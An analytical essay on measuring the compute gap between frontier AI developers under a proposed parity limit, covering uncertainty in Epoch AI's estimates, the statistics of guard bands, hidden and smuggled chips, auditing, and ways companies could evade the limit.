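For Anthropic, the main evidence is a leaked memo to OpenAI's investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Under a parity threshold, OpenAI might have a reason to exaggerate that number. OpenAI reportedly spent 2.4 times as much on cloud computing as Anthropic in 2025, but had only 1.4 times the power at the end of the year, so the gap would have exceeded a twofold limit if measured by spending, but not by power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, which could explain the difference.

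At Google and Meta, outsiders know roughly how many chips the company owns but not who uses them. The estimate for Google DeepMind multiplies Google's chips by the share already installed and by DeepMind's share of those:

4.98 million × 69% × 46% = 1.58 million.

DeepMind's share could be anything from a third to two-thirds. Meta divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its range for that split "pretty rough". The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise, because SpaceX has said which chips are in its two large sites near Memphis, and satellite images help date each expansion.

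The table gives the results in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals. The last column is the square root of the ratio of the upper end of the 2025 interval to the lower end.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Accurate to within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,740 (1,250–2,190) | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,580 (1,010–2,550) | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,720) | 1.4 |
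| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,640) | 1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 1.2 |

The figure for SpaceXAI was 615,000 when Epoch AI announced the estimates in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that the ranges for the inputs involve some guesswork, so the intervals are uncertain too. The estimates cover only American developers, and no comparable estimates exist for Chinese developers.

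The figures above are also nearly a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the gap between them has probably narrowed.

### Why a single training run is harder to see

A developer's compute stock only sets an upper limit on the size of its training runs. If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million of its H100-equivalents on one training run for three months at 40% utilisation, the run would have used 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 11 times as many as Grok 4 needed. Its real runs were almost certainly much smaller, because serving customers and running experiments used most of its compute.

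Few compute figures exist for the leading closed models of 2026, so an outside regulator would have to estimate the compute used in most training runs from incomplete evidence. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts such estimates into three classes.

| Class | 90% interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the total, or everything needed to calculate it except perhaps utilisation |
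| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the precision of the numbers |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | The hardware and training time are themselves estimates, as for GPT-4 |

The classes are coarse. A total published by the developer may be accurate to within a few per cent but still be classed only as "confident". Each class also reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and training data), so the compute figure may be more certain than its class indicates.

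When other details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, by comparing them with the scores of models whose training compute is known. This would be a poor way to enforce a limit in FLOP. A developer with unusually good methods would appear to have used more compute than it did, and the regulator might wrongly accuse it of a breach. Comparing its model only with models of similar efficiency reduces the problem, but the regulator would first need to know how efficient the developer was.

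### How large must the observed gap be?

Because the estimates are uncertain, a regulator needs a guard band, a margin by which the observed gap must exceed the limit before the regulator declares a breach. Suppose the estimate for each developer is within a factor k of the truth with 90% probability. Suppose also that the errors are independent and log-normal, so their logarithms follow a bell curve and an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it.

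1. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation of each log error is therefore σ = ln k / 1.645.
2. Dividing one estimate by another subtracts their logarithms. The variances of independent errors add up, so the log of the ratio has a standard deviation of √2 × σ.
3. Only 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. To be 95% confident that the true ratio exceeds a limit L, the regulator needs an observed ratio R whose logarithm is at least that far above ln L.

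The required margin is 1.645 × √2 × ln k / 1.645. The two 1.645s cancel, which leaves

ln R > ln L + √2 × ln k, or R > L × k^(√2).

Likewise, to be 95% confident that a developer is within the limit, the regulator needs an observed ratio below L / k^(√2). The table applies both formulas to a threefold limit. Its last column shows how large the true ratio must be for the regulator to have a 95% chance of declaring a breach.

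| k | Where such accuracy might come from | Breach if above | Within the limit if below | Detected 95% of the time at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Audited records | 3.2× | 2.8× | 3.4× |
| 1.3 | The estimate of OpenAI's stock in 2025 | 4.3× | 2.1× | 6.3× |
| 2 | The estimate of Meta's stock in 2024 | 8.0× | 1.1× | 21× |
| 3 | A "confident" estimate of a run | 14× | 0.6× | 67× |
| 10 | A "likely" estimate of a run | 78× | 0.1× | 2,000× |

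At k = 3, a leader could prove it was within the limit only if its observed compute was lower than the follower's. At k = 2, the regulator could not conclude that the limit had been broken until the observed ratio was 2.7 times the limit, a margin equal to about seven months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

Between the two levels, nobody can say with confidence whether the leader has exceeded the limit. Suppose the regulator observes a ratio of 2 at k = 2. The log ratio has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.60. On the log scale, the limit of 3 is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41, or 0.68 standard deviations, above the observation. If the regulator knows nothing else about the two developers, there is a 25% chance that the true ratio exceeds 3.

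The same uncertainty applies to real developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.7 times SpaceXAI's compute stock. When the two estimates have different accuracies, the margin is

e^√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)²),

which comes to about 1.37 for this pair. The regulator could declare a breach above 4.1 and compliance below 2.2, and 2.7 is between the two. The chance that OpenAI really had more than three times SpaceXAI's stock was about one in three, though this is approximate because the intervals are not exactly log-normal.

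The fivefold gap in estimated training compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5 would be even harder to judge. If both estimates were in the "confident" class, there would be about a 71% chance that the true ratio exceeded 3, which is too low to declare a breach.

Whether 95% is the right level of confidence depends on what happens when a test finds a breach. A leader exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of being falsely accused in each test. With four independent tests a year, the chance of at least one false accusation is 19%. That may be too high if a finding stops a training run. If the only consequence is a report, the regulator could ask for one whenever the observed ratio exceeds 3, and apply the guard band only to penalties.

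Uncertainty also puts whichever side has the burden of proof at a disadvantage. If the regulator must prove a breach, a secretive leader benefits, because worse estimates let it go further over the limit before the regulator can act. If the leader must prove compliance, it has a reason to disclose its compute. But the ratio also depends on the follower's compute, and the leader can't make the follower publish its figures.

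### Which errors cancel?

The guard band can be narrower if the same mistake affects both estimates. If a regulator thinks that an H100 needs 1,450 watts when it really needs 1,600, it will overestimate both developers' stocks by about 10%, and the ratio will still be right. For errors with a correlation of ρ, the margin becomes

k^√(2(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.5 and k = 2, the regulator could declare a breach at 6 times instead of 8. At ρ = 1, the regulator needs no margin.

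Some errors in the published estimates would cancel in a comparison between developers because the estimates share assumptions. The calculation for Anthropic uses the Nvidia chip mix and power figures from the one for OpenAI. But about half of Anthropic's capacity probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which a mistake about Nvidia wouldn't affect. Denain and Wu assume the same utilisation and rental prices for all the models they compare, so errors in those would cancel too. If one developer had better utilisation or a cheaper contract, the error from that difference would remain.

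Errors can also push the estimates in opposite directions, which makes the gap harder to measure. A regulator who credited a rented data centre to its owner instead of its tenant would overestimate one developer's compute and underestimate the other's. If the errors were perfectly opposed, the margin would rise to k², so at k = 1.3 the regulator could declare a breach only if the estimated ratio were above 5.1.

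A guard band doesn't help with disagreements about what to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire stock. The published estimate of OpenAI's compute probably leaves this out. Adding the full quarter would raise the ratio of OpenAI's compute to SpaceXAI's from 2.7 to 3.4, so the drafters would have to decide whose compute this is before anyone measures it.

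### Compute that nobody has counted

Hidden compute is the most serious problem because it biases the ratio in one direction. Suppose a leader has 2.5 times the follower's compute according to audited records, with k = 1.05, and the regulator confidently declares it within the limit. If the leader also has a secret stock half as large as its declared stock, the true ratio is 3.75. Measuring the declared chips more precisely would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer.

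A follower might hide compute too, so that the leader has to wait longer.

Chip smuggling shows how hard such stocks are to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in court cases and news reports about chips that had gone missing or been smuggled to China. To allow for unnoticed cases, it assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the traffic. It also made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China and how many chips each sells.

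The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. Combined, they gave 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total AI compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That corresponds to k = 2.3, a much larger uncertainty than for any of the five American developers. The estimate also covers the whole country, while a parity threshold would require working out which company had the chips.

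### What better measurement would cost

Auditors with inside access could quickly improve the estimates, because the companies already know some of the most uncertain numbers. For example, if Google and Meta told an auditor what share of their installed chips their AI laboratories use, k would fall from about 1.6 to 1.3 for each company, and the level for declaring a breach between them would fall from 5.9 to 4.4. To bring that level close to the limit itself, auditors would have to check the whole declaration, and to a much tighter margin than the 30% the European Commission allows for reported training compute.

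The evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit would mainly judge safety. Someone auditing compute would need contracts, chip inventories and records of what ran on each group of chips. Reviewing them takes skilled people, and an auditor who spends years inside a company may become too sympathetic to it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, considers what to do when the parties don't trust each other's records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the problem into checking the declared uses of AI chips and showing that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six kinds of evidence:

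- security features built into the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that observe the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three methods need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

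Chip and power accounting is closest to what outside analysts already do. It involves tracing chips from factory to buyer to data centre and comparing the totals at each stage. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went. Trade records can reveal similar differences. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

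Inside a data centre, the accountant would compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Ruling out a secret training run requires the unexplained difference to be very small. If a developer with a million H100-equivalents can't explain what 10% of them did for three months, those chips could have performed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, more than half of what Grok 4 needed. A 10% error hardly matters when checking a limit on compute stock, but it could hide the training of an entire frontier model.

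### Averages, and separate levels for entry and exit

A regulator could also reduce the error in its estimates by averaging them over several quarters. If errors were independent from one quarter to the next, averaging the log ratios over four quarters would halve the standard deviation of the error. At k = 1.3, the level for declaring a breach would fall from 4.3 to 3.6.

Real errors usually last longer than that. Someone who is wrong about DeepMind's share of Google's chips in March will probably still be wrong in June. If errors in different quarters had a correlation of 0.5, the level would fall only to 4.0, and the level wouldn't fall at all if the same error persisted all year.

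Averaging also delays action. In the invented example of developers A and B, A's new training run raises the ratio between their largest runs from 2.5 to 10. In the first quarter afterwards, the four-quarter average is about 3.5, just below the lower level of 3.6. It reaches 5 in the next quarter, by which time A may have started another run. With audited figures at k = 1.05, the regulator would notice in the first quarter.

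Setting a lower level for leaving breach than for entering it would stop random errors from switching the restrictions on and off. If the true ratio stayed at 4.3 and errors were independent, the observed ratio would fall below 4.3 about half the time. The rule could instead keep A in breach until the observed ratio fell below 2.1, the level that shows compliance with 95% confidence. Errors would then release A by mistake only about once in 2,000 quarters.

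But A would stay restricted for longer. If A's compute stayed constant and B's grew fivefold a year, the ratio would take about five and a half months to fall from 4.3 to 2.1, and roughly half of that time would come after it had fallen below 3. At k = 2, the ratio would have to fall from 8 to 1.1, which would take over 14 months. With data that poor, the rule would require the follower to draw almost level before the leader could continue.

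### Ways around the limit

A developer could make a training run less visible by splitting it between buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better methods for training across several sites make it difficult to exempt small data centres, including ones with hundreds or a few thousand chips. Exempting them would make the rule much cheaper to enforce. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, above the EU's threshold. But a developer would need about 40 of these sites for a year to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Failing to detect a few sites would therefore matter much less for a limit on the gap between frontier developers than for a low fixed cap.

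If a regulator counts chips by user, splitting a run doesn't change a developer's total. A developer could also split a run over time, by finishing a model within the limit and then training it further. A rule can account for this by counting both stages together, as the laws in California and New York do.

Rented compute is harder to track because the data center may not be publicly linked to the developer using it. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The smuggling estimate leaves out such rented compute, as would any inventory of the chips inside China.

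Ordinary rental contracts can also change the gap suddenly. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If SpaceX had handed it over at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's compute stock would have fallen from 635,000 to 355,000, and OpenAI's would have gone from 2.7 to 4.9 times as large. OpenAI would have broken a threefold limit because two of its competitors had signed a contract. A rule could exclude followers that choose to rent out their chips, but then a follower could escape the comparison by renting out only a few.

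A developer could also get around a limit on training runs by describing part of a final run as an experiment. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so the company could have doubled that share by cutting experiments and other research by about 11%, with no change in the total. An auditor could check whether a claimed experiment produced parameters that were used in a finished model.

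Limiting a developer's whole compute stock removes the reason to misreport what its chips are used for, because training, experiments and customer service all count. But Google and Meta could then declare some of their laboratories' chips as belonging to another part of the business, and move them back when nobody was checking. A limit on stock would also restrict a company that bought chips only to serve more customers.

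*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that could confirm how much compute and data a training run used. Regulators could then check that every published model came from a confirmed run, and treat one that didn't as a sign of secret training. This method would miss a model that a developer trained on chips without the devices and never published.

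### The secrets that checking would expose

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this information from competitors. Chip inventories and contracts would reveal how much a developer pays and how fast it can grow. The size and date of its next run would reveal its plans, and its utilisation would help a competitor work out how good the developer's engineers are. Devices that observe chips directly could expose much more, including the model, the training data and the code.

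Baker and colleagues therefore propose analysing such data on small computers that both sides have secured, so that inspectors learn whether the developer complied without learning how its model works. They would also limit inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They warn that without such restrictions, verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. If the system could also switch chips off, they would require several parties to approve a shutdown.

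Even a perfectly discreet auditor can't keep the size of the gap completely secret. If the regulator tells A that it may use up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP under a threefold limit, A can divide by three to learn that B's largest run used 2 × 10^26. If the regulator instead answers only yes or no to each plan, and it approves a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP but rejects one of 7 × 10^26, A still knows that B's largest run used between 2 and 2.3 × 10^26.

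The regulator could reveal less about B's run by rounding the permitted size down to a power of ten. A would then learn only that B's run used between 3.3 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But A could use no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a sixth of what the rule allows and less than B has already used.
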